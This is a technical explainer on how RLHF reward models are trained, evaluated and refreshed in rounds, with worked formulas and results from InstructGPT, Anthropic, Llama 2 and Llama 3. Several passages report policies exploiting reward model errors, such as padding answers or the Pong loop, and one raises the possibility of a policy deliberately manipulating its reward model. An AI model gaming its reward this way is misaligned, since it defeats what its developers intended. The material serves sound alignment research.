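The problem was that each response in a ranking of K appears in up to K−1 pairs. Shuffling scatters these pairs across the dataset, so if the labeller ranked nine responses, the model can update on the same one eight separate times in one pass. The pairs are also closely related. The top response, for example, wins all eight of its comparisons, so the model can lower its loss on the later ones by memorising that this text wins, without learning what makes it good.

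The team solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example. The model scores each response once, and the average loss over all the pairs is used for one update. Each response then contributes to one update per pass through the data, however many pairs it belongs to. Averaging also stops long rankings from dominating, as they would in a shuffled dataset of pairs, where a ranking of nine responses supplies 36 pairs and a ranking of four supplies six.

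The method also takes less computation, most of which goes into forward passes, where the model processes a prompt and a response to produce a score. Nine responses need nine forward passes, whereas scoring both responses again for each of the 36 pairs would take 72.

The team trained InstructGPT's reward model for one epoch, or one pass through the data, on 33,207 prompts in batches of 64, or about 519 updates. With nine responses to every prompt, a batch would contain 64 × 36 = 2,304 pairs. Most batches would have had fewer, because some rankings were shorter and the team dropped ties. Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by up to 50% made little difference, but further epochs quickly made the model worse on held-out comparisons. The team used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size. Versions with 175 billion parameters could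 reach a lower loss but trained less stably.

One epoch became the usual choice. *Llama 2* (2023) also used one, after finding that longer training could overfit. Newer results favor one epoch less clearly. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is a public test in which most questions require a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Of the many reward models trained for the same paper, eight of the best 18 had trained for two epochs. Kaufmann and colleagues found that the best number of epochs depends on the test. Two gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs from their training dataset, MultiPref, while three gave a higher score on RewardBench 2. Most of the gain from the third epoch was in spotting off-topic responses.

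Meta took grouping further for Llama 3, whose rankings contain two or three responses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta combined the prompt and all its responses, in random order, into a single input for the reward model. This only approximates scoring the responses separately, presumably because one response can affect another's score, but Meta found that it made training more efficient without reducing accuracy.

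### Why only the gaps matter

Labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the loss. The loss therefore doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, and a poem that scores 3 may be worse than an arithmetic answer that scores 1.

The scores can also fall in an odd range. Wang and colleagues' best reward model scored the responses in the original RewardBench from −33.5 to 2.65. Wang and colleagues recommend using such scores only to compare responses to the same prompt. By contrast, a model trained on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4 mostly gives scores in that range, so a developer can use it to discard every response below a fixed score.

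The size of the gaps between scores matters. Doubling all four scores in the example would make every prediction more confident. It would also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward in reinforcement learning, since differences in reward would double while the penalty stayed the same.

Developers therefore normalise the scores before training the policy. InstructGPT only shifted the zero point, but *Llama 2* describes whitening, which normally means shifting and rescaling the scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Meta found this important for stable training and for balancing the reward against the KL penalty.

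Meta also had to give the safety score an absolute meaning, because it used that score to choose between its separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The policy's reward was the safety score if the prompt looked risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The loss doesn't determine which scores count as unsafe, so Meta checked the threshold against labelled responses. Of the responses that scored below 0.15, 89% were unsafe, but they made up only 55% of all unsafe responses.

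### Scoring a whole ranking with Plackett–Luce

A reward model can also learn from the whole ranking at once. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. At each stage, the chance of picking a response is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each score among the responses still available.

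Suppose the labeller in the example had ranked C above D instead of calling a tie. The probability of the full order is:

P(A, B, C, D) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0 + e^0.5 + e^−0.5) × e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^0.5 + e^−0.5) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5)

The probability of the full ranking is 0.598 × 0.547 × 0.731, or 0.239. If all four scores were equal, it would be 1/24, or 0.042. The loss is −log 0.239, or 1.43. With the original tie, the calculation can stop after the second choice, which gives a probability of 0.327.

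For the strict order, the pairwise loss includes a sixth pair, C over D, and its mean rises to 0.264. Multiplying the six pair probabilities gives about 0.21 rather than 0.239. The values differ because the pairwise loss treats the six choices as independent, which allows contradictions that a ranking rules out, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

The Plackett–Luce and pairwise losses are identical for two responses, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. With more responses, both losses still estimate the same underlying scores if the Plackett–Luce model is correct, because it implies that any two of the responses follow the Bradley–Terry formula. However, they differ in how efficiently they use a limited number of rankings. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) analyses both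 approaches mathematically, including the splitting into pairs that InstructGPT used. When there are many rankings, standard statistical theory favours fitting the full ranking, but only if the assumed model is correct.

In experiments, splitting rankings into pairs has often worked at least as well as training on the whole ranking at once. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained reward models for simulated robots on ranked lists of ten behaviour clips. The pairwise loss led to a higher success rate on five of eight tasks. Its success rate was 79% against 18% on one task, but 78% against nearly 100% on another.

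*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) summarises similar findings from newer work. Lee, Yi and Oh proved that longer rankings can make learning more efficient under Plackett–Luce, but in their experiments splitting the rankings into pairs performed better and needed less computation. Xu and Kankanhalli found that when preferences are nearly certain, Plackett–Luce is less sensitive to small changes than the pairwise model, though both are very sensitive.

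The Bradley–Terry model's predictions are sensitive to small changes in near-unanimous preferences. If people choose A over B 99% of the time and C over B 99% of the time, the model predicts an even split between A and C. A handful of labels could raise the figure for A over B to 99.9%, which would raise the prediction for A over C to 91%.

Some developers have used Plackett–Luce for assistants, including the early open models Starling 7B and 34B. It makes no difference for teams that show labellers only two responses at a time.

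### Using the strength of a preference

The pairwise loss treats a slight preference and an overwhelming one in the same way. When labellers have marked how strongly they prefer a response, the loss can take this into account. *Llama 2* subtracts a margin, m, from the score gap:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

The margin increases with the strength of the stated preference. With a score gap of 1.0, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.693, which is the loss without a margin when the model scores both responses equally. The model therefore has to score clearly different responses further apart. The drawback is that a gap of 1.0 no longer corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

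Meta reported that the margin made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs that were easy to tell apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank with more data.

Wang and colleagues compared the plain loss, the margin loss and their own scaled loss on the same 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference. The scaled loss multiplies the plain loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the chosen response was slightly better, better or much better. This has a similar effect to repeating the strongest preferences three times in the data, and it requires no minimum gap. On RewardBench, the margin loss gave no overall gain. It raised accuracy on safety from 90.5% to 94.6% but lowered it on mathematics and code from 97.9% to 94.8%. The scaled loss gained 1.2 points overall.

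The advantage was much harder to see in finished assistants. Wang and colleagues adapted the three losses to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a test in which an AI judge compares responses, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with a margin of error of about three points.

A stated preference strength is only useful if labellers apply the scale consistently. ResponseRank (Kaufmann et al., 2025) avoids relying on the exact values. It sorts comparisons from strongest to weakest preference, usually within one labeller's work, and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. It applies Plackett–Luce to the score gap between the two responses in each comparison, instead of to the scores of single responses. It also adds an artificial item with a gap of zero at the bottom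 of every list, so that the model learns to score each preferred response above its rival.

Suppose the reward model's score gap is 2.5 for one comparison and 0.5 for another. If the labeller's preference was stronger in the first comparison, the model assigns that order of the comparisons a probability of 0.51. If it was stronger in the second, the probability is only 0.10, so the loss is much higher even though the model picked the right response in both comparisons. With a single comparison in the list, the method reduces to the ordinary pairwise loss.

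Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signs of preference strength on MultiPref, which has four labels per pair, and repeated the training 30 times with different splits of the data. Ranking pairs by how much the four labellers agreed raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over the plain loss, and matched the plain loss's score with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking them by labellers' stated strength of preference raised the score by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response time did not help, possibly because labellers had also spent time explaining their choices and answering other questions.

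The 3.0-point gain is the best evidence that strength helps, but it depends on having four labels per pair, and most projects collect only one. A team would need to compare this gain with the gain from spending the same money on new pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues did not train a language-model policy with these reward models. They did train policies on simulated control tasks, where ResponseRank generally helped but the differences were often within the margin of error.

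| Method | Training data | Baseline | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (*Llama 2*) | Meta's 1.4 million helpfulness and safety comparisons, plus public data | Plain pairwise loss | More accurate helpfulness model, mainly on clearly different pairs |
| Margin (Wang and colleagues) | 6,766 pairs | Plain loss, 91.5% on RewardBench | None |
| Scaled loss (Wang and colleagues) | 6,766 pairs | Plain loss, 91.5% on RewardBench | 1.2 points |
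| Scaled loss after training on ratings (Wang and colleagues) | The same pairs, plus ratings | Plain loss after training on ratings, 92.7% | 1.0 point |
| ResponseRank with labeller agreement (Kaufmann and colleagues) | MultiPref, four labels per pair | Plain loss | 3.0 points on RewardBench 2 |
| ResponseRank with stated strength (Kaufmann and colleagues) | MultiPref | Plain loss | 0.6 points, not significant |

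### Held-out accuracy and the finished policy

Most of these gains are in held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training on which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. To keep the test comparisons separate from the training data, the InstructGPT team split its data by customer, so that pairs from one ranking could not end up in both the training and test sets.

A reward model's average accuracy can hide large differences between easy and hard pairs. The helpfulness model in *Llama 2* was 63.2% accurate overall on Meta's helpfulness test. It was 80.7% accurate when labellers called one response significantly better, but only 54.7% accurate when they called the difference negligible or were unsure. Meta thought accuracy on the clearest pairs mattered most. It also argued that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model would directly improve the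 assistant.

Later research supports this for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by having each choose among 16 responses to every prompt. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. This is expected, because choosing the best response depends only on the order of the scores a reward model gives the responses.

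Accuracy was a much weaker predictor of reinforcement learning results. The same paper trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. The least accurate reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped when they came from a different base model than the policy. The paper therefore recommends that developers copy the training recipe of a good reward model instead of using the finished model.

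*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation. Reinforcement learning makes responses more likely when they score above the policy's average, so it learns slowly if the policy's usual responses get nearly the same score. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because it depends only on which response scores higher. Razin and colleagues proved that the minimum training time grows as the variance of the scores shrinks. By their formula, a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer.

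They tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a public reward model (the "gold" model) in place of human labellers. One set of rewards kept the gold model's order exactly but moved the scores closer together. These rewards were 100% accurate, yet they improved the policy more slowly than learned reward models that were 59–66% accurate on the policy's own responses. After one epoch, the policy's true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

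The negative figure comes from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to improve a policy, so it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. Averaging variance with accuracy gave the best prediction, at 0.94. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because a policy trained on an inaccurate reward model stops improving sooner and may get worse.

Some reward model errors can help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) gives an example with a very simple policy, where the correct rewards are 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others. If the policy starts out much more likely to write the mediocre response, training on the correct rewards keeps it writing that response for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy learns to write the best one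 without this delay. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes have little effect, good or bad.

Shang and colleagues used this to design an accuracy measure that does not count a wrong order as an error when the rejected responses all score below the policy's average. They trained four language models against 13 reward models, again with a gold reward model in place of people. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but no version reached a correlation of 0.4 and some correlations were negative.

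*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose a response. The models' accuracy on three test sets correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policies. When a choice counted as correct only if the reasoning also matched a reference explanation, the correlations rose to between 0.92 and 0.96.

The contrast is smaller among the six trained policies for which the paper lists full results. Across these, ordinary accuracy correlates with average performance at 0.65 to 0.81, and the stricter measure at 0.81 to 0.92. The very low figures must therefore depend on the few other reward models in the analysis. An AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, also both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasoning matched them. Checking the reasoning still seems to help, but six policies are too few to show by how much.

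Other researchers have tried to improve the tests used to evaluate reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores predict the results of best-of-N sampling and PPO better than other benchmarks do. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures calibration, using Plackett–Luce to turn the scores of four responses into the probability that each is best. In the worked example, A's probability is 59.8%, so a well-calibrated model should be right about 60% of the time when it is that confident. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but some models did well on only one of the two measures.

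A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on which responses it is tested on. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on responses from an existing public dataset and another only on responses from the policy they were about to train. On the public dataset's responses, the first model was 76.2% accurate and the second 63.0%. On the policy's own responses, the first was 58.7% accurate and the second 66.0%. A developer who tested only on the public dataset would have picked the model that was less accurate on the policy's responses.

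## Why a reward model goes out of date, and how new comparisons refresh it

Razin and colleagues found that a reward model is most reliable on responses like the ones it learned from. But reinforcement learning keeps moving the policy towards responses that score well, and after enough training the policy writes responses unlike any that labellers have compared. This difference between the responses a reward model learned from and those it has to score is called distribution shift. To reduce it, developers refresh the reward model by having labellers compare the newest policy's responses, then retraining the reward model on their choices.

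### How a policy finds the reward model's mistakes

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. If the policy came across the reward model's mistakes only at random, most of them would do little harm.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. In the mildest case, the score is the response's true quality plus a random error. If quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions, then each extra point of score brings, on average, this much extra quality:

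variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the error has half the variance of the quality, each extra point of score brings two thirds of a point of quality. The policy's quality rises more slowly than its score, but it never falls.

A policy can get worse when a pattern that held among the compared responses stops holding. Suppose longer answers usually won their comparisons because they contained more information. The reward model then scores longer answers higher, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. The training data has no counterexamples because no labeller saw answers that long. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT's prompts, where policies wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better.

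Bai and colleagues saw signs of the same problem early in their project, when they trained policies too much on harmlessness. One policy's average harmlessness score rose into the top end of the scores the reward model gave to labelled responses, where there were few comparisons to correct the reward model. The policy's helpfulness scores stayed within the range that the comparisons covered well.

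### Early evidence from Pong and summaries

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained reward models using only comparisons from the start of training. A program with access to the true score made the comparisons, so human error could not affect the result. The reward models learned only part of the goal, and policies trained on them sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the video game Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and hit the ball back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely. One plausible reason is that a beginner mostly loses points, so early comparisons contain many examples of losing a point and few of winning one.

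In their main experiments, the team collected comparisons throughout training, roughly halving the rate each time the number of training steps doubled. This gave them a usable reward model early and left some of the labelling budget for behaviour that appeared later.

Ziegler and colleagues ran a similar test on language models two years later. In their online runs, labellers judged the current policy's texts while it trained, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. Each retraining started from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. Halfway through training, the team had already collected three quarters of the labels it planned to add. In the offline runs, labellers saw only texts from the original model.

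On the two writing-style tasks, the online policies did no better than the offline ones, winning 50% and 52% of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues suggested this may be because those tasks needed so little data. For summaries, with 60,000 labels each, the online policy won on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts.) The offline summaries were also often inaccurate.

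The 64% win for summaries could partly reflect a lucky training run, because results varied a great deal between runs. In the same evaluation, a policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts, although more labels should not make a policy worse.

Online collection also caused practical problems. A bug in the labelling system, the reward model or the policy could stop all three. By the time the team identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's choices. The team said this was one reason it failed to notice that labellers were rewarding copied sentences. It recommended working in batches instead: collecting comparisons, training the reward model, training the policy against the fixed reward model, then collecting comparisons of the new policy's responses. Later teams mostly worked this way.

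### How true quality rises and then falls

These tests showed that an outdated reward model can mislead a policy, but not how far a team can safely train against one. Measuring that would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues simulated the labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the "gold" standard of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each of these models and tracked the gold score.

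The gold score first rose and then fell. The team described the curve using d, the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score was:

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

The constant α sets the rate of improvement at the start, and β sets how strongly the reward model's mistakes reduce it as the policy moves further away. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, values chosen only as an illustration, it looks like this:

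| KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

At a KL divergence of 4, a fifth of the way to the peak, the policy has made about 80% of its possible gain. At 148, it is no better than when it started, even though its score from the reward model it trains against has kept rising. The formula implies that the policy loses its entire gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the values of α and β.

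Larger reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the gain at the peak from 1.79 to 3.09.

The curve for best-of-N sampling has a slightly different formula, R(d) = d × (α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose it using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to up to 60,000.

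At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without a KL penalty had the same gold score, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. The team warned that this result might depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a penalty can keep a policy away from the reward model's worst mistakes but can't correct them.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that point, they all improved with more data. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. But α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the experiments did not produce an explicit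 law for dataset size. A team therefore can't use these curves to work out how many new comparisons a refresh needs.

Overoptimisation also occurs when a team trains without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's choices as a stand-in for true quality. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, but a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than its exact shape.

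The simulation probably leaves out some of the problem. The gold model and the smaller reward models all came from the GPT-3 family, so the experiment cannot detect mistakes they share. It also omits cases where labellers choose the wrong response. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for a policy capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately, though they thought their own policies were not that capable.

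Bai and colleagues found a similar divergence using real labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of them. Both reward models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one it was training against gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit mistakes particular to that model. Larger reward models were more robust. Here too, the comparison would miss any mistake that both reward models learned from their data.

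### The steps of a round

A round has five steps:

1. The team puts its best current policy into the labelling interface, often alongside other versions.
2. Labellers compare the responses, and the team sets some of the comparisons aside for testing. For *Llama 2*, Meta held out 1,000 from every batch.
3. The team mixes the new comparisons with the old ones.
4. It retrains the reward model on the mixture. Bai and colleagues trained a new one from scratch every time instead of updating the last.
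5. It trains a new policy against the new reward model, checks that people prefer it to the previous one, and starts again.

In the example of the policy that writes ever longer answers, labellers in the next round would compare some of those answers with shorter ones. If they chose the shorter ones, training the reward model on their choices would lower its scores for overlong answers, and the next policy would be rewarded less for writing them. These new comparisons are especially useful because they cover responses that the old reward model overrated. The same number of new comparisons between the original model's responses would mostly repeat what the reward model had already learned.

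New comparisons can only refresh a reward model if the responses differ in the relevant way. If every response is padded to the same length, labellers can't show that they would prefer a shorter one. Reinforcement learning worsens the problem because it tends to make a policy's responses less varied. Bai and colleagues partly dealt with this by deploying several policies at once, from different points in training and different rounds. Meta also had labellers compare each new version of Llama 2 with the one before. In both projects, the comparisons used for training also showed whether the newer policy was better.

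Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much repeated rounds should help. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k rounds of equal length, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gain in gold score becomes:

R(d) = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

In the earlier example, four rounds that each cover a distance of 2 would give a total gain of 4 × 1.45, or 5.8, compared with a best possible gain of 1.79 with a single reward model. But the formula would give an unlimited gain for an unlimited number of tiny rounds, so it must fail at some point. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this and left the limit and their assumptions for others to test.

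The assumption that α stays the same seems especially doubtful. As the policy improves, its responses become harder to tell apart, so each round may bring less improvement than the last. The formula also implies that repeated rounds do not reduce the random errors that make quality rise more slowly than the score. Reducing these errors takes more comparisons or more careful ones, whichever policy wrote the responses.

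### Five weeks of weekly updates at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues published one of the most detailed accounts of refreshing. They collected comparisons in three stages, from increasingly good models:

| Dataset | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The initial 52-billion-parameter model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
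| Rejection-sampled | The same model, with an early reward model picking the best of several responses, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Online | Policies trained by reinforcement learning, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

The online stage lasted about five weeks, so it brought in roughly 4,400 comparisons a week, or around 1,100 conversations at about four comparisons each. Each weekly update therefore added little to the 96,000 helpfulness comparisons the team already had, and none added red-teaming data.

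The accuracy figures all come from one reward model, trained on all three datasets and tested on held-out comparisons from each, so they don't show a reward model getting worse over time. Bai and colleagues took the drop from 74% to 67% as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart. The reward model also had fewer online comparisons to learn from, which may have contributed to the drop. Measuring how much the refresh improved accuracy would have required testing an older reward model on the online comparisons as well. Without knowing how often labellers agreed on each dataset, we cannot tell how close 67% is to the highest accuracy any reward model could reach.

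The final reward model's scores rose from stage to stage, with the base responses lowest and the online responses highest. Because more of the online responses were very good, the reward model could learn finer distinctions at the top of the range.

Labellers clearly preferred the online policies to policies trained on the first two datasets alone. But the online policies also had about 20% more training data, a reward model that could process conversations twice as long, and improved reinforcement learning settings.

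### What the controlled run compared

To rule out these explanations, Bai and colleagues trained two more policies for helpfulness only, with identical settings. One policy's reward model was trained on the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other's on the same number drawn from all three datasets, about 15,000 from each. Labellers compared the two policies at several points in training and clearly preferred the one whose reward model was trained on the mixture.

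The amount of data cannot explain this result, but the run does not isolate the effect of the weekly updates. A third of the mixture was rejection-sampled data, which came from the initial model and involved no reinforcement learning. That data alone might have produced much of the improvement. A more direct test would have compared a mixture of base and rejection-sampled data with a mixture of the same size that also included online data.

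The two policies were also trained on different prompts, because the team took many of the reinforcement learning prompts from each dataset's comparisons. Workers were probably writing better prompts by the end of the project. The workforce had also changed and probably improved, so the later comparisons may have been more careful as well as more up to date. But Bai and colleagues discouraged workers from repeating themselves, so experienced workers may have moved on to more obscure subjects.

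The controlled run is therefore good evidence that comparisons between better responses are more useful than the same number of comparisons between the initial model's responses, but weaker evidence that the better responses need to come from the latest policy.

Even with weekly updates, the reward model greatly overestimated how often labellers would prefer later policies to earlier ones. Much of the error came from differences in the prompts. During training, the reward model scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written. In the labellers' test, the policies being compared had also written every earlier reply in the conversation. When the reward model scored replies from those conversations, its predictions came considerably closer to the labellers' choices.

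Distribution shift can come from the conversation as well as the response. Bai and colleagues suggested two reasons for the remaining error. The reward model may still have overrated some of the policy's responses, and differences between scores may not add up as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

The KL penalty cannot have done much to prevent these errors, because the team set its strength to only 0.001. KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might have been unnecessary.

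### InstructGPT, Llama 2 and Llama 3

InstructGPT depended much less on new comparisons. Only some of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues collected involved policies trained with PPO, so their reward model learned mainly from responses like those the policy produced before reinforcement learning. This made it more important to keep the policy close to its starting point.

For Llama 2, Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the policy. Before training each new version, it collected comparisons of the latest version's responses, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on kinds of responses it was not trained on. Meta cited earlier research for this and did not report how much accuracy its own reward models would have lost without the new data. It started with public comparison data and kept using it as its own data grew, because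 it found no sign that the public data made the reward models worse.

For the first four versions, Meta used the reward model to pick the best of several responses to each prompt, then trained the policy to imitate the selected responses. It later added PPO. For the largest, 70-billion-parameter model, each PPO update took about 330 seconds and a run had 200 to 400 updates, so one run took 18 to 37 hours. That would fit easily between two weekly batches.

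Meta tracked progress by comparing each version of Llama 2 with ChatGPT. Meta's own reward models rated Llama 2 higher on both helpfulness and safety after the third version, but they may have favoured it because it had been trained against the same kind of reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the advantage was smaller, though the final version still won more than 60% of the time. When people compared the largest Llama 2 model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts, it won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%.

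To check for overoptimisation, Meta also scored the policies with a more general reward model trained on public datasets. The two kinds of reward model had not diverged. Meta suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason, but it had no version trained without updates to compare against. Each new version also used more comparisons and prompts, so the improvement between versions does not show how much keeping the reward model current helped.

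Llama 2 also became harder to provoke into unsafe responses. Over several rounds of red teaming and retraining, the number of prompts that provoked one fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour for the 7-billion-parameter model. The reward model may account for only part of this drop, because Meta also used the red-teaming results in other kinds of safety training.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds. After each one, Meta deployed several models, some specialised in areas such as programming, for labellers to compare. As the models improved, Meta asked labellers to write more complex prompts in the areas where the models still did badly. Otherwise, more and more of the comparisons would have been between two good answers to an easy question.

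The reward model also had a more limited role than in PPO. For each prompt, the latest policy wrote between 10 and 30 responses, and the reward model picked the best one for the next policy to imitate. Picking the best of 30 gives a KL divergence of at most about 2.4, by the formula that Gao and colleagues used, compared with about 10 in their largest best-of-N test. Errors in the reward model could therefore have only a limited effect on the policy in any one round, although small shifts can build up over six rounds.

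After the imitation step, Meta trained the policy directly on comparisons, using DPO. For this it mainly used the newest batches, so that the responses would resemble what the current policy wrote, but it trained the reward model on suitable comparisons from every round so far. The paper does not separate the effect of the new comparisons from that of the other data Meta added in each round.

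## What to keep from earlier rounds

When a new batch of comparisons arrives, a team that works in rounds has to decide how many old comparisons to keep, whether to continue using earlier reward models, which version of the policy to train next, and which responses to send to labellers.

### The arithmetic of pooling

The simplest choice is to keep everything. If each round adds the same number of comparisons, the newest batch makes up 1/k of the data in round k, which is half in round 2 and a tenth in round 10. Training a new reward model on all the data takes compute proportional to k, so the tenth model takes ten times as much as the first, and all ten together take 55 times as much. The newest batch's share can be even smaller. In Bai and colleagues' online stage, a typical weekly batch of about 4,400 comparisons was under 4% of the helpfulness data they had by the end.

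The newest batch can be a small share of the pooled data without much harm if it covers something new. If the policy has only just begun to write overlong answers, the old data contains few examples that could contradict the latest labels. A small share is a problem when old and new comparisons cover the same kind of response but the standard has changed. Suppose labellers used to prefer hedged answers to plain ones 70% of the time, and new guidelines cut this to 30%. If the change comes in round 2, the pooled data shows an even split. If it comes in round 10, the pooled figure is still 66%, so the reward model will keep favouring hedged answers. To give the newest batch half of the weight in round 10, the team would have to count each new comparison nine times, which risks the overfitting that the InstructGPT team saw when it trained repeatedly on the same comparisons.

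### A simulation of four rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared several ways of carrying data and models from one round to the next. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model supplied the preferences. They then trained a reward model and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds, but used four seeds for the configuration that used only the latest data.

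| What the team carries forward | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest batch, all batches, or a fixed-size sample drawn equally from all batches |
| Reward models | The latest model, the mean score of all models so far, the lowest score from any of them, or one model with averaged parameters |
| Policy | Restart from the supervised model, continue from the last policy, or start from a mixture |

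Pooling all the comparisons worked best. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, whichever comparisons the team kept, but pooling gave the highest scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The fixed-size sample did slightly better than the latest batch alone, and the order was the same in round 2. The paper shows these results mostly as curves and gives no single number for the size of the advantage.

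Much of that advantage probably comes from the amount of data. By round 4, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. The fixed-size sample is a better test of whether old comparisons help beyond adding data, and it barely beat the latest batch. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Their models were different, so the threshold may not apply here, but a team that starts with 1,000 comparisons has more to gain from pooling than one that collects 100,000 in every batch.

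Combining reward models was less effective. Taking the lowest score should stop a policy from exploiting a mistake that only one model makes, since a response scores well only if every model rates it highly. Taking the lowest score or the mean requires running every earlier model on each response, whereas averaging the parameters produces one model that takes no more compute to run than the latest. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither the mean nor the averaged parameters improved much on the latest model. With 160 million parameters, by round 4 the mean and the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling. These methods may therefore work better with larger models, although the team tested only two sizes.

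The choice of starting policy made a large difference. A policy that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in round 2 and did not recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4. Policies that restarted from the supervised model improved every round on the same kind of sampled data, so the failure cannot be due to the data. Continued training had made the policy's responses less varied, which gave reinforcement learning a narrower range of responses to learn from.

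The mixture starts each round between the previous round's starting point and its finished policy:

start of round k = (1 − η) × start of round k−1 + η × finished policy of round k−1

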